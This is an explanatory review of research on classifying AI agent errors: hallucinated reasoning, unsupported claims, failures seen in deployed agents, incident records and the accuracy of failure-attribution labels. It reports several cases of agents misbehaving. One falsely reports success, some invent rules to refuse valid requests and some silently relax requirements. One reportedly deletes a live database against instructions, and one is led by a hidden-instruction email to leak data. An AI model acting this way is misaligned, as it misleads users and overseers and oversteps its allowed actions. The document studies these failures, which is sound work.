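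The objection seems right for that sum, but it doesn't work for the notice under Regulation E, because the bank is also required to inform the customer. A customer who is never told that the bank wants written confirmation can't be expected to send it, even if the agent filed the dispute accurately.

An identity check is a harder case because it often only confirms what the agent would have guessed. A bank checks every company to find the few that are not what they claim to be, so an agent that skips the check and assumes each company is genuine may have a high success rate and still miss every fraud.

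The source of a rule therefore matters, and CXBench mixes rules from three sources. A regulation requires the notice. The researchers added the ban on agents filing requests themselves as a safeguard. A third rule, that an insurance agent must read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority, comes from company workflows. Yu and colleagues state that the cited regulations do not explicitly prescribe it. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 false passes, and dropping it would raise Qwen3.6 Plus from 18 full passes to 24. If annotators recorded the source of each broken rule, a company could fail a run for omitting a legal notice but only note that an agent skipped the calculator.

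A run that passes every check may still not comply with the law. Regulation E requires the notice when the customer reports the error, but CXBench accepts it at any point before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft. The researchers interpreted the regulations themselves. Software engineers and industry partners reviewed the rules, but the benchmark had no independent legal validation. A bank would still need its lawyers to decide which duties apply to its service and whether the checks cover them.

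## Controlled tests of unsupported claims

An agent can follow every required step and still make a claim that its work does not support. Researchers test for this by controlling what the agent sees, so they know which claims it had grounds to make.

### False claims and unsupported claims

A claim is supported only if the material available to the agent backs it up, so a true claim can still be unsupported. In the loan review, the agent cited a covenant that no document in the file contained. The covenant might exist in a contract that the bank left out of the file, but the agent would still have made it up.

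| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The accounts give EBITDA of £1.2 million, and they are right | The accounts give £1.2 million, but an accountant mistyped the figure |
| Unsupported | The agent invents a covenant that happens to exist | The agent invents a covenant that does not exist |

Hallucinated reasoning covers the whole bottom row. An annotator with only the trace can usually identify the row, but often not the column.

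Models can easily produce answers that are true but unsupported. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. Given the same empty input, three models identified Saturn, Mars and the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly on two biomedical image tests when the prompt named the test. Any correct answer it gave without the image was unsupported, regardless of its overall score.

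An unsupported claim can be an invented fact or an invalid inference. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these knowledge-based and logic-based hallucinations. The covenant is an invented fact. The agent would have made an invalid inference from real facts if it had noted that the firm repaid its last three loans and concluded that the firm could not default on this one. A program that searched the file for each cited fact would catch the covenant but accept the inference, because all three repaid loans are in the file.

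Agents often reach the right decision on poor grounds. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge refund claims, forum posts and Wikipedia edits. The first page often pointed to the wrong decision, and the agent had to find the decisive evidence elsewhere. In the results table, decisions scored higher than reasoning in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and task type (the paper's text gives 22). On forum posts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions and 28.0% for its reasoning. The two scores use different scales. Some of the correct decisions were probably lucky, because a moderator has only a few actions to choose from.

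Sakib and colleagues also found fabricated facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. A program picked out specific claims, such as numbers and page addresses, and compared them with the known facts of the case and the pages the agent had opened. If a claim only had to match a known fact, a correct guess about an unopened page would have passed. The program could also have flagged a correctly calculated total, since the total would not appear on any page.

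### Freezing a run before the risky step

Two runs of the same task soon diverge, which makes an unsupported action hard to reproduce. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) solved this by saving everything an agent had seen at one point and testing only its next action. (The benchmark is unrelated to the image study with a similar name.) The paper defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to at least one of three things.

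| Unfaithful to | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Pursues another goal, breaks a limit or acts on wishes the user never expressed | Using a made-up set of commands |
| The run's history | Contradicts or ignores its own earlier steps | Redoing a completed step |
| What the environment showed | Misreads or disregards what is in front of it | Clicking a button that does not exist |

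In one run, the agent had to message two employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open Mark Johnson's chat with a badly formed command, but the page stayed on Mike's. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the bad command to ignorance of the interface, so that action was wrong but not hallucinated. Sending the password was a hallucinated action because the page showed that Mike's chat was still open.

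They built the test in five steps:

1. They ran agents on tasks likely to produce one of six risky situations, such as an impossible goal or a question that the agent had no information to answer.
2. They read the traces and picked steps where the risk was visible and the agent had enough information to act correctly.
3. They saved the instructions, history and current observation at each of these steps as a snapshot.
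4. For more variety, they had a language model, o4-mini, rewrite details such as the question a colleague asks.
5. They gave each snapshot to the models under test, and an LLM judge marked the next action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

In one snapshot, the agent has asked a colleague for the list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. A DeepSeek model answered that Engineering had, although it had seen no evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user instead. The DeepSeek model's answer would count as hallucinated even if Engineering had organised the meeting.

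In 2025, the 13 models in the results table hallucinated in 26% to 44% of snapshots. Rates were highest for impossible goals, at 35% to 65%, while pop-up windows misled the models in at most 15% of cases. All of these models are now old. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary runs, because the researchers chose every snapshot for its risk, and testing a single action doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected itself a step later. On 160 samples, the judge agreed with human annotators 76% of the time and recognised 79% of the hallucinated actions.

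No one seems to have rerun the test on newer models, but Anthropic has tested a similar situation, in which a user asks for something that requires a tool the model lacks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of 500 such prompts, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. Earlier models often wrote out a fake command and its fake result, as if they had run it.

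### Planted tool results

A model can also receive the right evidence and answer with something else. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a planted value that differs from what the model would probably expect. For example, it may return a share price of $247.83 when the model would expect about $180 from its training data. The finance instructions tell the model to treat the tool's value as true, even if it is surprising. The other 250 tasks are questions about general concepts, which the model should answer without a tool.

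A model that calls the tool and then answers $180 has ignored the result. Soni made up the figure the tool returns, and $180 may once have been a real price, so the label depends on whether the tool's result supports the answer, not on whether the answer is true. A program first checks whether the answer contains the returned value. Two LLM judges then label the same trace, allowing for rounding and different formats, and the final label is the majority of the three.

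| Label | What the model does | Share of the 750 tasks, across 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Never makes a valid tool call | 11.8% to 28.5% |
| Result-Ignore | Calls the tool but does not use what it returned | 0.7% to 30.4% |
| Output-Fabrication | Calls the tool but adds details that it did not return | 0.1% to 2.4% |

Each response gets only one label, which hides some unsupported claims. The model glm-4-9b, which was left out of the main results, never called a tool, but in several answers it gave plausible values and named a tool as their source. Soni labels these answers as skipped tool calls, although the model also invented its evidence.

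To compare the fields, Soni excluded two Llama models that also called tools for most of the concept questions. Among the other 17, the median rate of ignored results was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Models may have stronger priors about share prices and market values, which compete with the tool's figures. Soni cautions that the gap depends on how easily a model can recall the value that the trap relies on, as well as on any difference in difficulty.

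The scoring may also contribute to the difference between fields, because the comparison uses only the program's labels, and the program can mark a correct number wrong because of its format. The program and the two judges agreed least in finance, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.71 in cybersecurity.

*HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations, gives another reason for caution about comparing fields. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 85.6% on medical guidelines and 25.7% on coding. With web search, the rates were 29.2% and 29.0%. Much of the apparent difference between the two fields therefore came from the model's lack of web search.

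### Forecasts from real and invented panels

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested invalid inferences by asking twelve models to advise a client on whether an asset would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web or reply that nobody can know. They gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, and in 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of real market indicators.

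In a separate experiment on 24 market events, Aggarwal tested whether the data had to be the real figures for each event, replacing some or all of the numbers with figures for the same asset from another date.

| What the model saw | Gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real data | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number from another date | 36.8% |

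The longer panel made forecasts more common whether or not its numbers were true. (Aggarwal sometimes calls the first condition "no panel", but it showed a price, a recent change and two indicators.) But in the first experiment, a full panel that was obviously for a different asset cut the share of responses with forecasts to 3.5%.

Three Claude models account for nearly all of the effect. They gave a forecast in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and in 40.3% with the full panel, whether the full panel was real or entirely invented. Of the other models, four never gave a forecast, three nearly always did, and two changed only slightly between panels. The result therefore applies more to one developer's models than to models in general.

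The measure also counts any probability as a forecast, even 50%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% would cut the 54.0% to 7.5%. Many clients would accept "about 52%" as an honest answer to an unpredictable question. Aggarwal's best reply is that the forecasts were slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

The models could recognise when nobody could know the answer if they were asked to check. An instruction to decide this first reduced the rate of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

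Fabricated evidence can also change the probability a model states. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a model estimated a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025. After reading five fabricated articles, it estimated 95%.

An annotator should treat these cases differently. A model that correctly quotes a number from an invented panel has made a false but supported claim. The model's confident forecast is unsupported, and would be even if the panel were real. In the Tether case, the main fault was trusting a bad source, because the articles would have justified a much higher estimate if they had been genuine.

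### How wide the word has become

Many researchers use "hallucination" for far more than unsupported claims. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides agent hallucinations into five types, by whether they arise in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. Its definition includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" that result from overconfident behaviour.

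Several of the 18 causes they list are errors that have their own names elsewhere. Omitting a step, putting steps in the wrong order and misattributing a cause can all lead to a reasoning hallucination. Leaving out an input to a tool is itself an execution hallucination, and a distorted camera lens can cause a perception hallucination. This scheme would put the late ownership check, the claim about relationship managers and the missing covenant under the same heading.

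Other work extends the term "hallucination" in different ways. LexAgentHallu applies it to a wrong appeal deadline, and *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to calls to tools that do not exist or with inputs that the tool does not define. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) attributes part of the change in meaning to agents, whose actions as well as statements can be unfaithful to the evidence. A broad definition suits a survey of everything that makes agents unreliable, but it does little to help a developer choose a fix.

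### When to add the hallucination label

A causal, terminology or process error should also count as hallucinated reasoning only if the agent relied on something specific that is missing from the trace, such as a fact, a quotation, a rule or an action it says it took. If everything the agent relied on is in the trace and it drew the wrong conclusion, the narrower label is enough.

| Error | Narrower label only | Add hallucinated reasoning |
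|---|---|---|
| Causal misidentification | Concludes from the bank's real default rates that managers lower defaults | Cites a trial of relationship managers that is not in the file |
| Terminology misuse | Treats EBITDA as cash available for debt | States that the bank's policy defines cash that way, when it does not |
| Process error | Approves the loan before checking the owners | Records the ownership check as complete before doing it |

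By the same rule, a cloud agent that blames the wrong component based on a real alert has made only a causal error. If the alert it cites does not exist, the error gets both labels.

*MCAIR* (2026) uses the term "agent completion unfaithfulness" for when an agent fails a task but reports success. An agent that skips a step and says so has made a process error but has not hallucinated.

Errors based on invented rules also need both labels. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), models had to predict how software would respond to a request to store three wildlife observations. The request was valid, but four of the six models rejected it because of restrictions the software did not have. One treated 38.75 as an invalid latitude. Similarly, a bank's agent that refused a loan because of a made-up rule would have both misapplied the procedure and invented its grounds.

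Annotators should use the label "hallucinated reasoning" alone for invalid inferences that fit none of the narrower types, such as the conclusion that a firm can't default because it repaid three earlier loans. "Misread tool output" is a better label for a copying error, because the annotator can see which figure the agent misread.

The rule also needs an exception for general knowledge. An agent can explain what EBITDA stands for without hallucinating, even if no document in the file defines it, and models earn credit for answering ToolFailBench's concept questions from memory. But claims about the firm, the file or the agent's own actions need support in the trace.

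## Failures observed in deployed agents

Evidence from real products and customers' tasks is a better guide to the errors agents make in ordinary use than controlled tests, where researchers choose the situation. It can also help establish who has to fix a failure. It includes problems that most benchmarks leave out, such as broken software libraries, reports in an unusable format and answers that change from one run to the next.

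### Repeated runs of one finance agent

In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the ready-made agent that comes with the Vals Finance Agent Benchmark. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, and uses seven tools to search company filings and answer analysts' questions. The traces come from runs on the benchmark's questions, not from use by customers.

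The researchers first ran the agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing its configuration. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria. The highest and lowest scores came from consecutive runs, between which 28 criteria changed from pass to fail or back. A developer who changed one instruction and gained ten criteria could not tell whether the change had helped. (The first run used a different search index, but neither extreme came from it.)

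To find out who should fix the failures, Galeone and colleagues ran nine other questions three times each, and 20 of the 27 runs failed. They used a language model to analyse the failed traces, then a table written in advance to match its findings to the part of the system that needed repair.

| Part | Who repairs it | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whoever writes the agent's policy | 13 |
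| Tools | The platform engineer | 3 |
| Data | The data owner | 0 |
| Model | The model risk team | 4 |

These counts depend on the rules used to classify failures. A failure counts as a model failure only if the analysis identifies no missing or wrong instruction and the agent already had the facts it needed. A looser reading of this rule raises the number of model failures from four to five. The count of zero for data failures also depends on the classification rules. In one run, the agent read a company's 2024 annual report although the 2025 report was in the same search results. This counts as an instruction failure because an instruction to check the reporting period might have prevented it.

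Four other language models read the same 20 traces without seeing the first analysis. They named the same fault as that analysis in 75 of 80 comparisons, but attributed it to the model in 66 cases and to the instructions in only one. In 12 of its 20 labels, Claude Opus 5 quoted an instruction that the agent had broken and still attributed the fault to the model.

Galeone and colleagues explain that the readers were identifying who had erred, whereas the table lists who owns the repair. This explanation is incomplete because the researchers had told the readers to choose the part by who owns the repair. When an agent breaks an instruction it already has, the repair could be a clearer instruction, a check in the software or a better model. Readers often can't tell from the trace alone which would work.

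An automated system then tried to improve the agent, making one change at a time. To cut costs, it moved the step that reads documents to a cheaper model and told the agent to ask all its questions about a document at once. On the nine held-out questions, the cost fell to 34% of the original (95% confidence interval 22% to 58%), and the share of criteria met fell by 3.7 percentage points. Galeone and colleagues count this drop in criteria met as noise, but its confidence interval includes a loss of almost nine points.

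The attempt to improve accuracy partly targeted terminology misuse. In five traces, the agent found the right figures but gave an ambiguous term the wrong scope, for example by confusing gross and net interest. New rules for such terms helped raise the score on the original 18 questions by 14 points, but the score on the held-out questions rose by only 1.5 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +7.2. Even the gain on the original questions was unstable. The agent's answer to a question about Target and Walmart went from meeting three criteria to meeting all eight, then back to three in both later rounds, although the new rules were still in place.

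If 13 of the 20 failures came from the instructions, better instructions should fix some of them. No repair has confirmed this diagnosis, though the small gain does not disprove it, because the system wrote its rules for other questions.

### Tasks from seven companies

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 94 tasks from seven companies, covering hiring, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. The tasks keep the vague wording and unstated requirements of the original requests, but the agents ran in isolated test environments. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in another product, Codex, so the software around the model made a large difference. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

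The study describes six failure modes. The last column gives the closest match among the report's four errors.

| Failure mode | Example | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | A wrong start date in a clinical trial shifts every later visit | Depends on the first error |
| Poor subjective judgement | The agent misses signs of leadership in a CV | None |
| Failed information retrieval | The agent reports an old funding round as the latest | Hallucinated reasoning |
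| Contradictory sections | A market is worth $50 billion on one page and $80 billion on another | None |
| Misread constraints | The agent reads a tolerance of ±10 V as ±5 V | Terminology misuse or process error |
| Wrong format | The customer's software can't use a reasonable analysis | Process error, if a rule set the format |

An early error can cascade and spoil a whole investment report. If the agent puts a company in the wrong industry, it estimates the size of the wrong market, chooses the wrong companies for comparison and analyses the wrong competitors. The same kind of cascade occurs in finance benchmarks with chained questions.

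Some procurement tasks had requirements that no selection of parts could satisfy. Most responses proposed a selection anyway and relaxed a requirement without saying so, and a company might have ordered the parts. Similarly, in the controlled test of frozen runs, models hallucinated most often when the goal was impossible. A selection that relaxes a requirement may still be useful if the agent says which one, but an agent that presents it as meeting every requirement has made an unsupported claim.

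In the healthcare tasks, models also misused terminology by confusing a "protocol deviation" with the more serious "protocol violation". They made a process error when they recommended a lower dose without recognising that a safety assessment had to come first. None of the six modes covers mistaking a correlation for a cause.

Lu and colleagues based their error analysis on about 130 results. The agreement they report (kappa 0.69 to 0.78) is for grading answers, not for assigning failure modes. Some low scores may also reflect differences of opinion. In one hiring task, the agent had to pick six of 24 candidates, and the answer key was the company's shortlist. If the company also chose six, picking at random would score 25 on average. The best agent averaged only 39 across the hiring tasks, but some of the candidates it chose may have been as good as those the company preferred.

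The researchers also surveyed 27 companies linked to a startup accelerator. Unstable output was the most common complaint, at 59%, ahead of hallucination at 41%. After changing a model or prompt, 63% had little confidence that the new version was better. The variation between identical runs of the finance agent suggests the companies were right to be cautious.

### Faults in the software around the model

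Many failures begin outside the model. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 resolved bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source projects on GitHub. They examined a sample of 385 and identified 34 types of fault, which they grouped by the part of the system involved.

| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | A faulty stopping rule keeps the agent running |
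| Context and memory | 67 | A component returns nothing where the next one expects data |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | The agent passes a tool an argument it does not support |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A library update breaks the installation |

(The published counts add up to 370, not 385.)

To study how faults spread, the researchers looked for fault types, symptoms and root causes that often appeared in the same report. They measured each link by its confidence:

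$$\text{Confidence}(X \rightarrow Y) = \frac{\text{reports with both } X \text{ and } Y}{\text{reports with } X}$$

Changes in outside libraries were the root cause of 26 of the 28 reported installation failures (confidence 0.93), so a developer who sees this symptom can start by checking the library versions. Problems tracking the agent's state caused 12 of the 24 reported cases of odd agent behaviour (confidence 0.50). Workflows that stopped unexpectedly had more varied causes, because a fault in an early step may not cause visible trouble until several steps later.

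These links do not show that one fault caused another, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Some links are also true almost by definition, such as the one between faulty exception handling and unhandled exceptions.

The four errors in the loan review barely appear in this taxonomy. People report bugs to a software project when a program crashes, but they are unlikely to do so when an agent misuses EBITDA in a memo. One of the 145 developers who reviewed the taxonomy noted that many failures look correct but are logically wrong. *Wink* (2026), which draws on developers' use of coding agents inside one company, also describes failures that public datasets do not contain.

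### From a software fault to a false report

A fault in the software can also lead a model to make an unsupported claim. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 failures of a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. All were silent, meaning that the automatic checks raised no useful alarm. In one case, the failure spread in four steps:

1. A malformed character in material from the web broke a request to a model, which produced an error message.
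2. A logging function put the error message where the program stored notes for the next step.
3. A model searched the notes for trends and wrote about a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
4. The assistant sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The hallucinated reasoning began with faulty code, as it did in one run of the eye-disease study. The main repair was to send log messages to a separate channel. Changing the model's instructions alone would have left the error messages among its notes.

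The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output noticed about 70% of them. The system's 4,286 software tests caught almost none, partly because Wu excluded failures that the tests had caught. Failures that nobody has noticed are also missing. Wu, who runs the system, classified the incidents with help from Claude and without independent annotators.

### The records an investigator needs

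Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the scaffold. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose an action or carry the action out. An investigator needs three kinds of record to tell the three groups apart. The questions in the last column come from the loan review.

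| Record | What it contains | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside information, stated reasoning, actions, and the inputs and outputs of each software component | Did the agent see the cash-flow statement? |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, change logs and, for serious incidents, access to the system itself | Did an update remove the bank's definition of available cash? |
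| Tool information | Tool version, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Did the document tool return an incomplete file? |

Public reports of agent failures rarely include the agent's logs. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or correctly identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway.

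Logs often contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted versions in incident reports and keeping the full versions for investigators. They cite Anthropic's 2025 default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days as a reasonable starting point. But a 30-day limit would have erased the earliest logs of Wu's 60-day failure before anyone noticed it. Wu proposes that every report also state how long the failure went unnoticed and who discovered it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends also reporting how much autonomy the agent actually had during the run. It warns that manipulated input may exist only briefly, so the system has to save it when it appears.

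### Incident counts and failure rates

One well-documented incident shows that a failure happens in use. Estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many runs there were and how many failures went unreported, even when hundreds of incidents have been published. Suppose two banks each run an agent 10,000 times. The first has 100 failures and publishes 50, while the second has 500 and publishes five. The first bank's agent would look ten times worse in the public record, although the second bank's agent fails five times as often.

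The same problem affects the largest collection here, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. Real harm occurred in 38% of all the records, but in 89% of the accidents and attacks observed in use and 2% of the weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on how many of each kind the registry contains. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they state that their counts are not failure rates.

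A company can measure failure rates for its own agent if it records every run, including the successful ones. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) reports a more controlled test of an online marketplace's internal agent, with each question run three times with two model configurations. It links each type of failure to a likely fix, such as better definitions or a rule that stops the agent from skipping steps. The resulting rates would still apply only to that agent and those questions.

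Public incidents are useful for finding gaps in tests. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security test whose 1,054 cases all begin with an attacker's instruction. An agent could therefore pass the whole test and still make destructive mistakes when no attacker is involved.

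## Tests of whether the labels are right

Failure rates and suggested repairs are reliable only if the labels behind them are correct. Researchers have tested labels most thoroughly in failure attribution, the task of identifying the step that contains the decisive error and, in multi-agent systems, the agent responsible. Judges now match the labels far more often than they did in 2025. But a simple program can predict some of the labels without analysing the failure, and few labels are supported by evidence that the labelled step caused the failure.

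### The decisive error and its scores

Write a failed run as a sequence of steps, $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent had got step $t$ right and then carried on. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \tau \text{ fails and } \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

A judge reads $N$ failed runs and names a step $\hat{t}_i$ in each. If $y_i$ is the step that the annotators labelled and $a(t)$ is the agent that acted at step $t$, the two usual scores are:

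$$\text{step accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{t}_i = y_i] \qquad \text{agent accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(\hat{t}_i) = a(y_i)]$$

Both scores compare the judge with the label $y_i$, because nobody observes $t^*$ directly. A judge therefore loses a point when it finds the true cause of failure in a mislabelled run.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents counts the films that appear in two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieves one list at step 12. At step 16, an assistant agent overlooks *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth on that list, and the answer given at step 19 is five films instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, so a judge that named another of the assistant's steps would identify the right agent but the wrong step.

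### Who&When and current accuracy

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, and a hand-built team produced the other 58, which average 29. *AgenTracer*, which introduced a model trained for this task, reported that the accuracy of the leading reasoning models at the time was generally below 10%.

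Late-2026 scores are much higher. The table includes two newer datasets, TraceElephant and Who&When Pro.

| Failed runs | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When, all | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Agent that can re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
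| Who&When Pro, text sample | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The first two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages in these rows are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over the newer Opus 5 on long runs (39.3% against 35.7%) is a difference of one run.

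DeFA improves a model's results by making it work in stages. The model first maps which steps used the output of earlier ones. It then flags suspicious steps, traces each back to its source and forward to its consequences, and finally chooses the decisive error. When Deng and colleagues instead gave GLM-5.2 the whole trace and asked it once for the decisive error, it found the exact step in 17.9% of the Who&When runs but came within one step in 46.7%, so many of its misses would still have sent a developer to roughly the right place.

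On Who&When Pro, DeFA located the right step in 80.3% of runs but named the right type of error, which matters most for an error taxonomy, in only 41.0%. That is well above chance for a scheme with 18 types, but a team that relies on a model to count its agents' errors by type should expect many wrong labels, even when the model has found the right step.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models that misidentify the failing step still contain information about which step it was. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the failing step. On the short runs, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of cases, while a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. They then used some of this information to change the model's answers without further training. They identified attention heads (components that control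 which parts of the text the model uses) that tend to focus on the failing step, and fed those heads' majority vote into the heads that produce the answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 30.2%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about failures than their answers show. Their probes support this only in part, because each probe was trained on labelled runs from the same dataset. A probe could have learned patterns in the labels, such as where errors tend to fall, that a prompted model was never given.

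### What the record leaves out

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. Their dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three agent systems. It includes every input, output and tool log, each system's configuration, and working software for re-running the system.

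When Chen and colleagues gave a judge the fuller record and let it search the trace, it found the decisive step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when they hid the inputs and the configuration. The fuller record also raised agent accuracy from 54% to 66%. Letting the judge re-run the system from a suspected step added about three points to step accuracy, or six more of the 220 runs. In all these tests the judge knew the correct answer to the original task, which a developer investigating a real failure often won't. Without the answer or re-runs, step accuracy was 26.1%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

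TraceElephant also defines the decisive error differently from Who&When. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, Chen and colleagues label the missed check as the decisive error. Suppose the bank in the loan review had a second agent to verify ratios. The decisive error would still be the use of EBITDA at step 3 under the Who&When definition, but in TraceElephant it would be the second agent's failure to object. Either label could be useful, but step accuracy on one dataset is not comparable with step accuracy on the other.

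A fuller record might also have revealed a software fault in Who&When. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 long runs ended when a model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator, whose request the filter had blocked, and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web browser. Some of these runs might have failed anyway because of an earlier mistake, but the labels have no way to record the crash, and a judge that always blamed the browsing agent would score well against them.

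### When experts disagree

Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) presents MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs that three screened experts labelled independently. For every step, each expert decided whether it had helped cause the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blames a step because they expect the agent to begin with a web search, while another accepts starting with code and considers the step sound.

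MP-Bench keeps these differences and ranks the steps in each run by the share of experts who flagged them, so a developer can start with those all three flagged. In and colleagues report that models sampled several times recover much of the experts' range of attributions and give similar reasons. They conclude that models scored low in earlier tests because the benchmarks accepted only one answer.

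That conclusion is only partly convincing. A model that makes several guesses is more likely to match at least one expert, but a developer then has to investigate every guess. The task in MP-Bench is also broader than the one in Who&When, because several steps can contribute to a failure even if only one is the earliest whose correction would have prevented it. In the loan review, using the right measure of cash at step 3 would have stopped the approval, and so would checking the ratio against the policy just before step 4. Step 3 is the decisive error only because the definition picks the earliest. A benchmark that accepts both answers would be fairer to a judge that named step 4.

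Wang and colleagues found a similar spread when they had Claude reread 88 of the Who&When runs and mark the step where the error first entered. Claude chose the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier step usually introduced a wrong assumption in a plan, and the labelled step then acted on it. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 later cases by hand but report no human check of the other annotations, so the results are stronger evidence that the choice of step is debatable than that the original labels are wrong.

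### Labels that a simple program can guess

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators' judgement by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. The researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly, injected one error, and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, so they know which step was responsible.

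The injection can leave marks, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests to find out whether a judge's score could come from such marks:

- Input restriction: a simple program sees only part of the run, such as one step at a time. If it can find the labelled step, a judge does not need to compare steps to score well.
- Cue following: the researchers move the suspected clue but leave the error where it is, then see how the judge's answers change.
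- Residual accuracy: they score the judge only on the runs that the simple program gets wrong.
- Aggregation: they recompute the ranking with a different mix of failures or a different metric.

On 311 Who&When Pro runs of a text-game agent, a classifier that used only the words of one step at a time found the injected error every time. GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it in 58.8% of runs. The even simpler rule of picking the last step with recorded reasoning found it in 310 runs, because the software had stopped recording the agent's reasoning after the injected error.

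Judges trained on these labels learned to rely on the empty fields after the error. Four of them scored 99.7% to 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled those fields with plausible reasoning. The same change lowered untrained judges' scores by at most 9 points.

These clues probably did not inflate the untrained judges' scores, because the judges did not follow the gap and rewording the faulty step hardly changed their accuracy. The classifier may also have succeeded because the mistake is explicit in the injected step, in which case a careful reader could spot it there too. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests cannot rule this out. But if one step is enough to reveal the error, the benchmark does not test the harder skill of comparing a step with the rest of the run. The loan review requires that skill, because step 3 looks wrong only when compared with the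 bank's policy.

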